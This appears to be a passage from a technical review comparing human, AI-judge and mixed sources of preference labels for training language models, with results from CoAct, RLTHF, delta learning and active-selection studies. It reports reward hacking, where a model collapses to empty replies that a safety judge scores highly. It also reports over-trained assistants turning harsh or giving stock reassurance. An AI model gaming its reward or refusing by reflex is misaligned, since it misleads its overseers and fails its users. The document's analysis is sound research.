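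The pool included models of different sizes from the same family. These models write in a similar style but differ in quality, so a reward model is less likely to learn that a particular style is always preferred.

A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%. Adding human-labelled data from three of those four datasets to its training raised the average to 71.0%, but accuracy on the fourth, WebGPT, rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human labels seem to have improved the model's predictions only for the groups of annotators who supplied them.

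Cui and colleagues then used the reward model trained partly on human data to train a 13-billion-parameter language model. Its average win rate against older OpenAI models on three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and had also supplied most of the training labels, so the gain may partly reflect its preferences. On 266 comparisons that people also judged, the trained model's average win rate was 64% according to people and 67% according to GPT-4. The two differed more on individual benchmarks. People gave the model a win rate 11 points higher than GPT-4 did on one benchmark and 15 points lower on another.

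Using the same AI judge to label training data and score the results is convenient, but the judge's errors may go unnoticed. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the tools built to label preferences cheaply also made large-scale evaluation possible, and later supplied rewards based on written criteria.

### Preference pairs without a judge

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a developer may not need a judge. They hypothesize that a model can improve by learning from two responses no better than its own, as long as one is better than the other.

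In one experiment, a small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After learning to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1. The model had learned to write more headings, and none of the pairs ranked an answer lower for having too many.

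Geng and colleagues applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. For 271,000 prompts, its developers had collected responses, many from much larger models, and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced the response pairs. They took each preferred response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and each rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using model size as a rough guide to quality and accepting that the smaller model's answer would sometimes be better.

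| Preference data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B preferred to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B preferred to Llama 1B | 61.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3B preferred to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen responses, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

The last two rows compare two ways of labelling the same responses. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of pairs, and changing the labels on the other fifth did not improve the average. For another open model, Olmo 2, the method averaged 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 from the model's original preference data.

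Pairing a larger model with a smaller one doesn't always help. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results generally improved as the quality gap between the two models widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left it worse than before. Both responses in each pair were probably much better than Tülu's own, and training made Tülu less likely to produce either. Developers therefore still have to test which models to pair.

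The theory explains how two weak sources can teach a stronger model. Geng and colleagues analyse a linear classifier, the student, that learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a worse one. This moves the student's weights towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Let α be the cosine similarity between a model's weights and the correct weights, with subscripts 0 for the student, *c* for the better teacher and *r* for the worse one. Training helps, at least at first, if

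$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

*N* measures how much the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's existing errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the first term is 0.096. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, the second term is usually only about 0.013 in size with 2,000 dimensions, so the student improves. Improvement is less certain if all three models share the same errors.

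### What open models use

According to Melikidze and colleagues, developers used delta learning to train Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open model families. The developers of Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 used preference data scored by AI judges. In the Tülu 3 recipe that Geng and colleagues describe, GPT-4o's scores determined every preference pair, at a cost of less than 4 cents per prompt. Llama 2's developers had relied on over a million human annotations.

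These recipes show that developers can train useful open models without buying new human preference labels, though the models may still depend on earlier human judgement. Tülu's starting model had already learned partly from human-written answers. The Qwen models used to make the delta pairs had also been through their own post-training, and any human feedback used there would influence the new model without being counted.

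Delta learning is also less flexible than a judge. Melikidze and colleagues point out that it relies on one model family, so it depends on which subjects that family's training data covers. If neither the large nor the small model knows the correct drug dose, their sizes don't indicate which answer is safer. Delta learning also lost its advantage in Melikidze and colleagues' tests with SimPO. Geng and colleagues did get gains with SimPO, but these were gains over the starting model, which are easier to achieve than an advantage over other ways of choosing pairs.

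### When a model judges itself

A *self-rewarding* language model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them using a judging prompt. It is then trained to prefer its highest-scoring responses to its lowest-scoring ones, and the new version repeats the process. This method doesn't need a stronger model, and the model's judging may improve along with its writing.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* provides evidence for a single round. When the judge was the same size as the model being trained, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. After correction for length, the figure was 59%, the same as with the larger judge, although the small judge's labels matched human labels on only 63% of summary pairs. In another test, on helpful dialogue, the judge was identical to the starting model. It rated each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without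 a separate reward model, and people preferred the trained model 66% of the time.

Xu and colleagues object that a model can reinforce its own errors in this way. Suppose a model trained with the DPO loss wrongly gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B. If it labels A the winner, training raises that probability and makes the error harder to correct. If it uses its own 70% as a soft label, the gradient is zero and it learns nothing. Self-judging can therefore help only if the judging prompt draws on knowledge that the model's response probabilities do not reflect.

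Supporters of AI labelling can reply that a model can often judge answers better than it writes them. When it compares two answers, it may detect a mistake that it would have made while writing. Written principles and step-by-step reasoning can help it detect more of these mistakes. In *Constitutional AI*, models criticised and corrected harmful answers that they had just produced.

Geng and colleagues' results suggest that a model can also learn from its own answers if it has something worse to compare them with. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate its own answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 62.7, while training it instead to prefer those answers to a smaller Llama model's raised the score to 64.3. Their formula suggests that if the student is 80% accurate and acts as its own better teacher, and the worse teacher is 70% accurate, training helps only if the correlation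 between their errors is above about 0.53. Moving away from the worse model reduces the student's faults if that model has the same faults in a stronger form, but mostly discards what the worse model gets right if its faults are unrelated.

When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant too far against an AI-labelled reward, it became too harsh or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but someone first had to notice the problem. Reward models trained on human labels can fail in similar ways, so the AI labels were not necessarily the only cause.

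None of these experiments tests the most worrying case, in which the judge changes with the model and its errors build up over many rounds. The judge stayed fixed in both *Constitutional AI* and *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Keeping the judge fixed, or using a different model as the judge, prevents this feedback loop but does not remove the judge's existing errors. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* warns that training may amplify a judge's biases, and recommends treating trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

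### The work left to people

Even strong supporters of AI labels leave several jobs to people, including deciding what the judge should reward. Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally for research and wanted a wider group to revise them before real use. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

Another use for human labels is to check the AI judge, because a sensible change to its instructions can make it worse. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the judge agreed with human labels on 77% of summary pairs when it had detailed instructions. Adding eight worked examples lowered this to 70%. The researchers could detect the drop only because they had 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each task.

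People also evaluate the finished model. Bai and colleagues collected 18,409 human comparisons for this purpose, about a tenth of the number of AI harm labels. People therefore do a much smaller share of the work, but a small sample can miss rare failures. Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements against three annotators on 400 pairs. If a judge failed on one pair in 50, a sample of that size would contain about eight failures, too few to show which kinds of prompt cause them.

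## The case for splitting labels between people and AI

Active selection leaves most of the pool unused, and with AI labelling nobody checks for errors. Some researchers would therefore have a model label the pairs it can judge reliably and people label the doubtful ones.

A made-up example shows how splitting labels between people and AI can improve accuracy. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 pairs are easy. An AI judge is right on 95% of the easy pairs and 55% of the hard ones, while people are right on 85% of both. The judge alone would label 87% of the pairs correctly, and people alone 85%. If the judge labels the easy pairs and people label the hard ones, accuracy rises to 93% with only 2,000 human labels. If people labelled 2,000 random pairs instead and the judge labelled the rest, accuracy would be 86.6%, slightly worse than using the judge alone.

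*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) draws on earlier research on decision-making for two conditions that such a gain requires: people and the AI must make different errors, and there must be a way to exploit the difference. If people in the example were also right on only 55% of the hard pairs, the split would do no better than the judge alone.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls combining human and AI labels *hybridisation*. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested it on fact-checking AI outputs. The study used the AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with human ones, and the combination beat either source alone. Unlike facts, however, many preferences cannot be looked up.

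### How CoAct divides the pairs

CoAct, which Xu and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, adds AI labels to the active learning loop. The model being trained produces these labels using *self-consistency*. If a model solves a problem several times and usually reaches the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right, because independent mistakes tend to produce different answers.

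One round runs as follows:

1. The current model writes eight responses to each prompt in a batch, which contains 1,675 prompts in the mathematics experiments.
2. A response with the most common final answer becomes the preferred response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response.
3. A threshold separates consistent pairs from inconsistent ones. In mathematics, a pair is consistent if at least four of the eight responses share the most common answer. In physics, it takes five.
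4. The oracle checks the 150 least consistent pairs and reverses any label that is wrong.
5. The oracle also checks 150 of the consistent pairs, those whose prompts are least similar to prompts with verified labels.
6. The model writes new prompts modelled on the consistent pairs that the oracle confirmed. It makes pairs from them in the same way and keeps the consistent ones.
7. The model trains on the oracle's 300 labels and on its own labels for the remaining consistent pairs.

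Suppose five responses to a word problem end in 12, two in 15 and one in 18. The model ranks a response ending in 12 above the one ending in 18, and the pair is consistent. If only three responses had ended in 12, the pair would be a candidate for the oracle, and CoAct would discard it if the budget ran out before the oracle labelled it.

Step 5 is meant to find mistakes that the model makes consistently, which can't be detected from the vote count alone. It compares prompts by the distance between the model's internal representations of them. In the last round with Llama 3, the oracle found wrong labels on 83–87% of the pairs that this rule selected, depending on the dataset. That left only about 19 to 26 confirmed pairs out of 150 for step 6.

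Reversing a label does not always provide a correct answer. If all eight responses are wrong, the model learns to prefer one wrong answer to another. If all eight reach the same answer, the pair lacks a less common answer to reject. This probably happens often with a model that already solves most of the problems.

### What CoAct achieved

Xu and colleagues trained two models for four rounds, with 300 oracle labels a round. The datasets were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and the physics questions in WebInstruct. They compared CoAct with random selection and three rules based on Muldrew's work, though their version of the gap rule picks the smallest gaps instead of the largest. The table shows accuracy after the last round, averaged over three random seeds.

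| Model | Dataset | Before training | Best alternative | CoAct | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 23.53% | 39.41% | 43.58% | 4.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 4.62% | 13.07% | 14.46% | 1.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | WebInstruct | 7.69% | 14.87% | 15.97% | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 88.39% | 94.58% | 94.84% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 4B | MATH | 69.17% | 70.89% | 75.71% | 4.82 |
| Qwen3 4B | WebInstruct | 35.92% | 52.48% | 53.96% | 1.48 |

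CoAct finished first in all six comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' results, its final lead over the strongest alternative ranges from 0.26 to 4.82 points and averages 2.2, although they claim a lead of 4 to 8 points. The WebInstruct test has only 156 questions, so CoAct's lead there is about two questions.

CoAct needs a model that is already right fairly often. Llama 3 started at under 5% on MATH. After one round, it had reached only 8.46% with CoAct, while every alternative was above 11%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to self-labels that were too noisy. CoAct took the lead only in the third round.

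CoAct also trained on more data than the alternatives, which used only the 300 oracle labels from each round. CoAct's training sets contained 865 to 1,792 pairs. In the physics experiments, each batch had 500 prompts but each training set had at least 1,350 pairs, so most of the pairs came from prompts that the model had written.

To find the source of the gain, Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method from the Llama 3 experiments:

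| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle labels only | 36.38% | 11.95% | 13.53% |
| With new prompts | 39.85% | 13.34% | 13.89% |
| With self-labels on existing prompts | 41.23% | 12.12% | 15.21% |
| With both | 43.58% | 14.46% | 15.97% |

With oracle labels only, CoAct did worse than the best alternative on all three datasets, so its lead comes from the additional AI-labelled pairs, not from choosing better pairs for the oracle. But no version used AI labels alone, so the experiment does not show how much the 1,200 oracle labels contributed.

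GPT-5, rather than people, labelled the pairs, and it also received the reference answers. In another test, GPT-5 judged the pairs without those answers, and the results were about the same. Xu and colleagues conclude that a strong language model can replace human annotators, but the test only shows that GPT-5 could judge these problems without the reference answers.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that all the tasks had answers that could be checked. The vote in step 2 counts final answers, which poems and replies to someone who is grieving do not have. CoAct would therefore need another measure of consistency before it could label most of the pairs that developers now pay people to compare.

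### How much AI labels can add

Xu and colleagues also offer a theorem about mixing labels. It concerns the *shortfall*, the difference in expected reward, after the KL penalty, between the best possible model and the trained one. Suppose that a developer has *M* correct oracle labels and adds *N* AI labels, each with a probability *e* of being wrong. The theorem states that

$$\frac{\text{shortfall with oracle labels only}}{\text{shortfall with both kinds}} \ge \sqrt{1 + \frac{N(1-2e)^2}{M}}$$

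An AI label is worth (1 − 2*e*)² of an oracle label, where *e* is the fraction of AI labels that are wrong. That is 0.36 if 20% are wrong and 0.01 if 45% are. Adding 3,000 AI labels to 300 oracle labels is therefore equivalent to adding 1,080 oracle labels in the first case and 30 in the second, which shrinks the shortfall by a factor of 2.1 and 1.05 respectively.

CoAct reports smaller numbers. In the last GSM8K round with Llama 3, the training set had 734 AI-labelled pairs, and GPT-5 disagreed with about 19% of the labels CoAct had constructed. If the AI-labelled pairs have that error rate, the factor is 1.4.

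The proof does not justify the words "at least". It derives an upper limit for each shortfall and divides one limit by the other. But two shortfalls that are at most 10 and 5 could be 3 and 4, so dividing the limits gives little information about the ratio of the actual values.

The proof also treats (1 − 2*e*)² as the exact value of an AI label, although it shows only that this is an upper limit. The value equals that limit when the responses are evenly matched. But if the better response should win 98% of the time and the error rate is 20%, an AI label supplies only 4% as much Fisher information as an oracle label, not the 36% given by the formula. Pairs with a right and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem are closer to this case, so the formula probably overstates the value of CoAct's AI labels.

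### When a model repeats its mistakes

A more serious problem is the assumption that errors are *symmetric*, meaning that every AI label has the same chance of being wrong. If 600 of the 3,000 AI labels are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, any 100 similar pairs have about 80 right labels and 20 wrong ones. The model still learns the right preference, but with less confidence.

Now suppose that all 600 errors concern percentages, which the model always miscalculates in the same way. The pairs about percentages then have no correct AI labels to outweigh the wrong ones. The overall error rate is still 20%, so the formula still gives a factor of 2.1, but the model becomes more confident in its mistake. Adding more AI labels of the same kind would reduce the predicted shortfall but make the actual error harder to remove.

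CoAct's results show that such clusters exist. GPT-5 disagreed with 10–19% of the labels in the last round with Llama 3, depending on the dataset, but with 83–87% of the labels on the consistent pairs farthest from verified pairs. If the errors had been symmetric, the two rates would have been about the same.

The oracle's checks on consistent pairs are meant to address this, but they correct only the pairs the oracle sees, so other pairs with the same mistake can remain in the training set. A developer could treat several wrong labels in one area as a warning and leave out every similar pair until people have checked more of them. The developer would give up some AI labels to avoid training on a shared mistake.

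Another option is to use the oracle's answers to estimate and correct the bias in the AI labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) develops a theory of this for a fixed budget covering both correct answers and human comparisons. Its method chooses which kind of label to buy for each item, then combines the purchased labels with AI labels in a single estimate. Correcting the bias requires human labels on some pairs that the AI labels with high confidence, which a developer would not collect by sending people only the pairs the AI is uncertain about.

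### Other ways to divide the work

CoAct has the model label consistent pairs and the oracle check the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty et al., 2025) instead has a model label everything and then looks for labels that people should correct. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) uses a small set of expensive ratings to train a cheap labeller. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) uses human labels to guide AI labelling of millions of pairs.

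| Method | Expensive labels used | Who supplied them in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| CoAct | 17–35% of each training set | GPT-5 with reference answers |
| RLTHF | 6–7% of the dataset | An existing human dataset, partly altered |
| Proxy reward model | 1,700 ratings, used to label about 15,000 pairs | GPT |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | At most about 4% of the 26 million pairs | People with search engines and AI tools |

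The Skywork figure is an upper bound because Liu and colleagues do not report the number of human labels. The stage that involved people produced about a million pairs in total, but language models labelled many of them.

### Correcting the AI's labels

In RLTHF, GPT-4o first labels every pair. RLTHF then trains a reward model on these labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly the model's scores support each label. A reward model learns the patterns that most labels share, so a label that contradicts its scores is more likely to be wrong. RLTHF keeps the labels with the strongest support, reverses those with the weakest without human review, and sends the pairs ranked just above the reversed ones to people for labelling.

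In each round, people add labels for 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole, and RLTHF trains a new reward model. The final reward model relabels the entire dataset. To keep the AI labels from outweighing the human ones, RLTHF includes each human label four times and leaves out some of the AI labels that are doubtful according to the reward model.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the trained model's responses with the starting model's on 4,000 prompts.

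| Training labels | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF used the same number of human labels as the random version (6% of the Anthropic data and 7% of the summaries), so its advantage comes from choosing and using them better. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, the reward model's accuracy on the Anthropic data rose from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. Accuracy reached only 75.7% without human labels, and only 75.8% with human labels but without the two adjustments.

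The result that RLTHF beat training on human labels for every pair needs more caution. Its lead of a little over 2 points is about two standard errors, and some of the "human" labels were not the ones people gave. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed each label that did not match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the altered labels as correct in all their experiments.

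They altered the labels because annotation errors in the public datasets tend to fall among the hard pairs that RLTHF selects, and the altered labels did produce better models than the originals. But the correction required the full human dataset, so a developer starting without labels could not make it. The alteration also removed many of the labels that are hard for a reward model to learn. People labelling new hard pairs would make some of the errors that the experiment removed, so 6–7% is probably too low an estimate of the human labels needed.

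### Training a cheap labeller

RLTHF uses human labels both in the final dataset and to train the reward model that helps produce it. Chen and colleagues instead use all the expensive labels to train a *proxy reward model*, which then labels the training pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 examples and had it write four responses to each of up to 16,800 prompts. GPT rated a small selection of these responses from 0 to 5, with a written justification. The proxy, a second Llama model, learned to imitate these ratings, scored the remaining responses, and paired the best response to each prompt with the worst.

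With 1,700 ratings, the best version raised the model's score by 1.33 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.26 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with five worked examples in the prompt. Using the same ratings directly as training data added less than 0.1 points. These results suggest that a small set of ratings improves a model more when it is used to train a labeller, although the gains are modest and the models are old.

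Chen and colleagues also compared random selection with choosing varied responses to rate, so that every unrated response was close to a rated one. With 1,700 ratings, the best active version beat random selection by only 0.15 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.26 on MMLU, less than the typical variation between runs. More ratings did not always help. With 4,800, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 0.82 points, even though the proxy had become more accurate. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise in a weaker proxy may keep the model from fitting the proxy's preferences too closely.

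A proxy can also keep passing some pairs to another labeller while the language model trains. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a reward model scores most responses and sends the pairs it is uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. This worked better than sending DeepSeek-R1 the same number of random pairs. The paper suggests sending the most uncertain pairs to people instead, which would also add labels on responses unlike those in the existing data, but it does not test this.

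However, if the reward model is wrong about a pair but has high confidence, the pair is never sent to the stronger judge. CoAct's checks on consistent pairs are one way to address this. A developer who routes pairs by uncertainty could similarly reserve part of the budget for pairs on which the reward model has high confidence.

### Human labels as a guide for AI labels

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the largest of these projects and the only one in the table that collected new labels from people. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets, many with AI labels of uncertain quality. They aimed to find and correct the bad labels.

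The first stage ran for eight rounds. People verified a "gold" set of pairs, and Liu and colleagues used it to test a reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For each pair it got right, they retrieved fewer: four if it had given the correct winner a probability of 60%, and one if it had given 90%. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

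Besides settling one pair, a human label in this design can expose a weakness in the reward model, direct AI labelling towards similar pairs and show the AI how to judge them. CoAct and RLTHF rely on the model to identify doubtful pairs, whereas the gold set can reveal errors that the model makes with full confidence, if people have labelled some pairs of that kind.

The second stage used no further human labels. Pairs stayed in the dataset if the reward model's preference matched their existing label. Otherwise, the language models judged them again. Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it as a filter. About 26 million pairs remained. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

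In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the first reward model. Liu and colleagues also compared ways of checking labels in a single round. Checking by language models without human examples raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI checking without them.

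This is the strongest evidence here that human labels contribute something AI labels lack. But Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the newest reasoning models for large-scale labelling, and a better AI judge might narrow the difference. They also told annotators to follow set guidelines for each pair, which made the labels more consistent but less likely to reflect minority preferences.

The human advantage also depended heavily on how people worked. In another comparison, the reward model started with a score of 71.0:

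| What annotators could use | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and how to judge it | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Annotators without AI help improved the reward model only slightly. Most of the gain came from combining human judgement with AI help on the same pair, so a developer who sends hard pairs to people without that help can expect a much smaller benefit.

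The type of help matters too. Jain and colleagues found that people checked facts more accurately with an AI assistant, but relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. A developer who shows annotators the AI's verdict on a doubtful pair may therefore pay for a human label that repeats the AI's mistake.

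## Does selection beat random sampling?

Muldrew and colleagues' selection rule reduced the number of labels needed on film reviews by about a third, and DeepMind reported a reduction of nine-tenths with a different rule. In 2026, Oh and colleagues compared active with random selection in 27 settings and found no consistent gain. Together, these results suggest that selection can beat random sampling, but the gain depends on the rule, how much the available responses differ and how the labels are used to train the model.

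### Early doubts

Researchers had doubts about selection before they applied it to language models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They used an ensemble of reward models and requested labels on the clips where the models disagreed most. Compared with random queries, this selection made performance worse on some tasks. By a later count, it helped on about three-quarters of the tasks.

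Collecting every label at the start of training clearly worsened the results. In Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. Training needed new labels as the player's behaviour changed, whether they were actively selected or randomly sampled.

Later control experiments also found small effects. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each labelled 100 pairs of paths through a maze. On their pooled labels, random selection scored 122.5 and ensemble disagreement 122.6, while three other active rules scored between 103 and 107. The paper suggests that selection matters more when there are more pairs to choose from. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs out of ten times as many candidates, but random selection achieved most of the possible performance.

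Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested selection on a language reward model with 417 million parameters, trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For each of 4,096 labels, they drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the human label on the one that looked most informative. They tried choosing the pair with the predicted preference closest to even, the pair with the most ensemble disagreement, and a pair picked by a form of Thompson sampling. Over five seeds, none of these methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

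To find out why, they trained a simulated oracle on the full dataset and used its probabilities to generate new labels, so they could measure exactly how wrong the ensemble was on each pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared).

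Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike. Each started as a copy of the same pre-trained model with a new random final layer, and was trained on a different random half of the data. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pre-trained model, but this also gives every member the same errors. They thought an ensemble might work if it had thousands of members, or if it used several models pre-trained separately.

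The fixed random networks in DeepMind's later ensembles address part of this problem, but it is less clear whether disagreement in those ensembles tracks error more closely. *RewardUQ* (2026) criticises earlier work for measuring the trained model's performance but not the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The 2022 result is therefore a reason for caution about one kind of ensemble on one task. Gleave and Irving also noted that their pool of existing summaries may have contained fewer informative pairs than a model could generate.

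### Twenty-seven comparisons with random selection

Oh and colleagues tested selection on newer models that write their own responses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on preferred responses before DPO. The training data included 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The selection rule was similar to Muldrew's hybrid of response entropy and implicit reward gap.

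The labels came from AI judges of very different quality. DeBERTa is a small, weak reward model, Skywork is a strong one, and Beaver is a reward model trained for safety. The others were three versions of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the training pairs also measured the trained model's win rate against the model before training. The table summarises win rates averaged over three seeds.

| Judge | Settings | Random higher | Active higher | Random's average lead |
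|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.6 points |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 | −0.5 points |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 | 4.5 points |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 | −7.5 points |

Random selection came out ahead in 17 of the 27 settings. Many of the differences are small, and a few runs that went badly wrong account for most of the largest ones. With GPT-5, random selection won all six comparisons, which is a more consistent result, and a worse one for active selection, than "no consistent gain" suggests. On instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B barely improved when trained on actively selected pairs, winning 49–52% of comparisons with its starting point. It won 53–58% when trained on random pairs.

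The rule of choosing large implicit gaps may itself be responsible. As the models get better at predicting preferences, it uses more of the budget on labels that only confirm predictions already made with high confidence.

### When a higher win rate hides a worse model

Oh and colleagues also tested the models on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Some models with high win rates had lost much of their ability. In one run, Gemma-2B trained on Beaver's harmlessness labels, and its average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps and to 4 after 300. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%.

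A safety model preferred an empty response, presumably because it contains nothing harmful. The same judge supplied both the labels and the final score, so the score rose as the trained model exploited the judge's weakness. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with DeBERTa's labels, did produce text, but when asked what naphthalene does, it denied that an election had been rigged.

The main evidence for active selection comes from these fragile settings. For Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge, accuracy on the seven tests fell by 9.55 points under random selection (standard deviation 15.90 over three seeds) and rose by 0.06 points under active selection (standard deviation 0.36). Two nearly unchanged runs and one that lost about 28 points would produce the random-selection figures, so active selection seems to have avoided a collapse rather than improved every run.

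This protection was not reliable. On harmlessness, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in three settings with random selection and in none with active selection. On instruction following, it fell that far in three settings with each method. With DeBERTa's labels on Llama-3.2-3B, the active version collapsed, losing 9.42 points, while the random version gained 1.11. No collapse occurred with a GPT-5 judge, so a developer worried about collapse might gain more from a better judge than from active selection.

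### What selection costs in computation

On an Nvidia H200 processor, one cycle of labelling and training took 9 seconds with random selection and 181 seconds with active selection, or 20.2 times as long. The extra time was spent generating candidate responses and calculating their entropy and reward gaps. Oh and colleagues conclude that this extra time would be hard to justify even if active selection brought a small gain.

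That conclusion depends on who supplies the labels. Assuming the processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about $0.19. Even if a cycle produced only one label, this would be well below the $0.67 estimated for a human comparison of short summaries, though three times the price of a GPT-4 label in 2023. Three minutes also matter little to a developer who waits a week for each delivery of human labels. For that developer, the lack of gain from this rule is a better reason to avoid it than the computing time.

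Some forms of selection increase the time by less than a factor of 20. In DeepMind's experiment, the model wrote 16 responses per prompt whether the learner chose two at random or by disagreement, so choosing by disagreement added only the computation needed to train and run 100 small heads.

### Strong models and informative responses

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. The first is that modern models learn so much in pre-training that alignment mostly adjusts their style, which almost any broad sample of pairs can teach. The second is that the current model's responses are close to those that training needs to correct, so even a random pair is informative.

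Their experiment is consistent with both explanations but can't test either, because it didn't include weaker pre-trained models or a condition that used old responses. Other results suggest that the first explanation doesn't always hold. Melikidze and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model that was already well trained, yet their new selection rules produced more than twice the DPO gain of random pairs. How much room a model has to improve on a task may matter more than how strong it is overall. With Qwen3, CoAct barely led on GSM8K, where the model already did well, but led clearly on MATH.

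The second explanation fits better. Melikidze and colleagues chose from the responses of 30 models of very different sizes, so a random pair could easily have much less contrast than other available pairs. Samples from a single model differ less, which leaves a selection rule less room to improve on random choice.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model above 7 billion parameters, used two sources of prompts and did not cover coding or long reasoning. Most importantly, they tested only one active rule, which already looked weak on larger models. Yang and colleagues had found that choosing pairs with large implicit gaps worked worse than choosing pairs at random, and Lin and colleagues had found that Muldrew's method did worse than random selection on Llama 2. The new study adds strong evidence against that rule, but provides little evidence about rules that favour close calls,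 variety or disagreement within an ensemble.

Published descriptions of selection rules can be misleading. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates rules that look for a clear margin between responses from rules that look for uncertainty. It puts Muldrew's method in the second group, although the method favours pairs with the widest margins. Xu and colleagues also say that Muldrew's rule picks the least certain pairs. A success or failure of "active preference learning" therefore means little unless one knows which pairs the rule chose.

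### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the main experiments on language models. Each result is relative to randomly sampled pairs in the same setup, not to an older training method.

| Experiment | What the labels trained | Pairs chosen | Source of the responses | Result against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Reward model | Close calls, ensemble disagreement or Thompson sampling | Existing summaries | No significant gain |
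| Oh and colleagues | Language model, by DPO | High entropy, then large implicit gap | Current model | No consistent gain |
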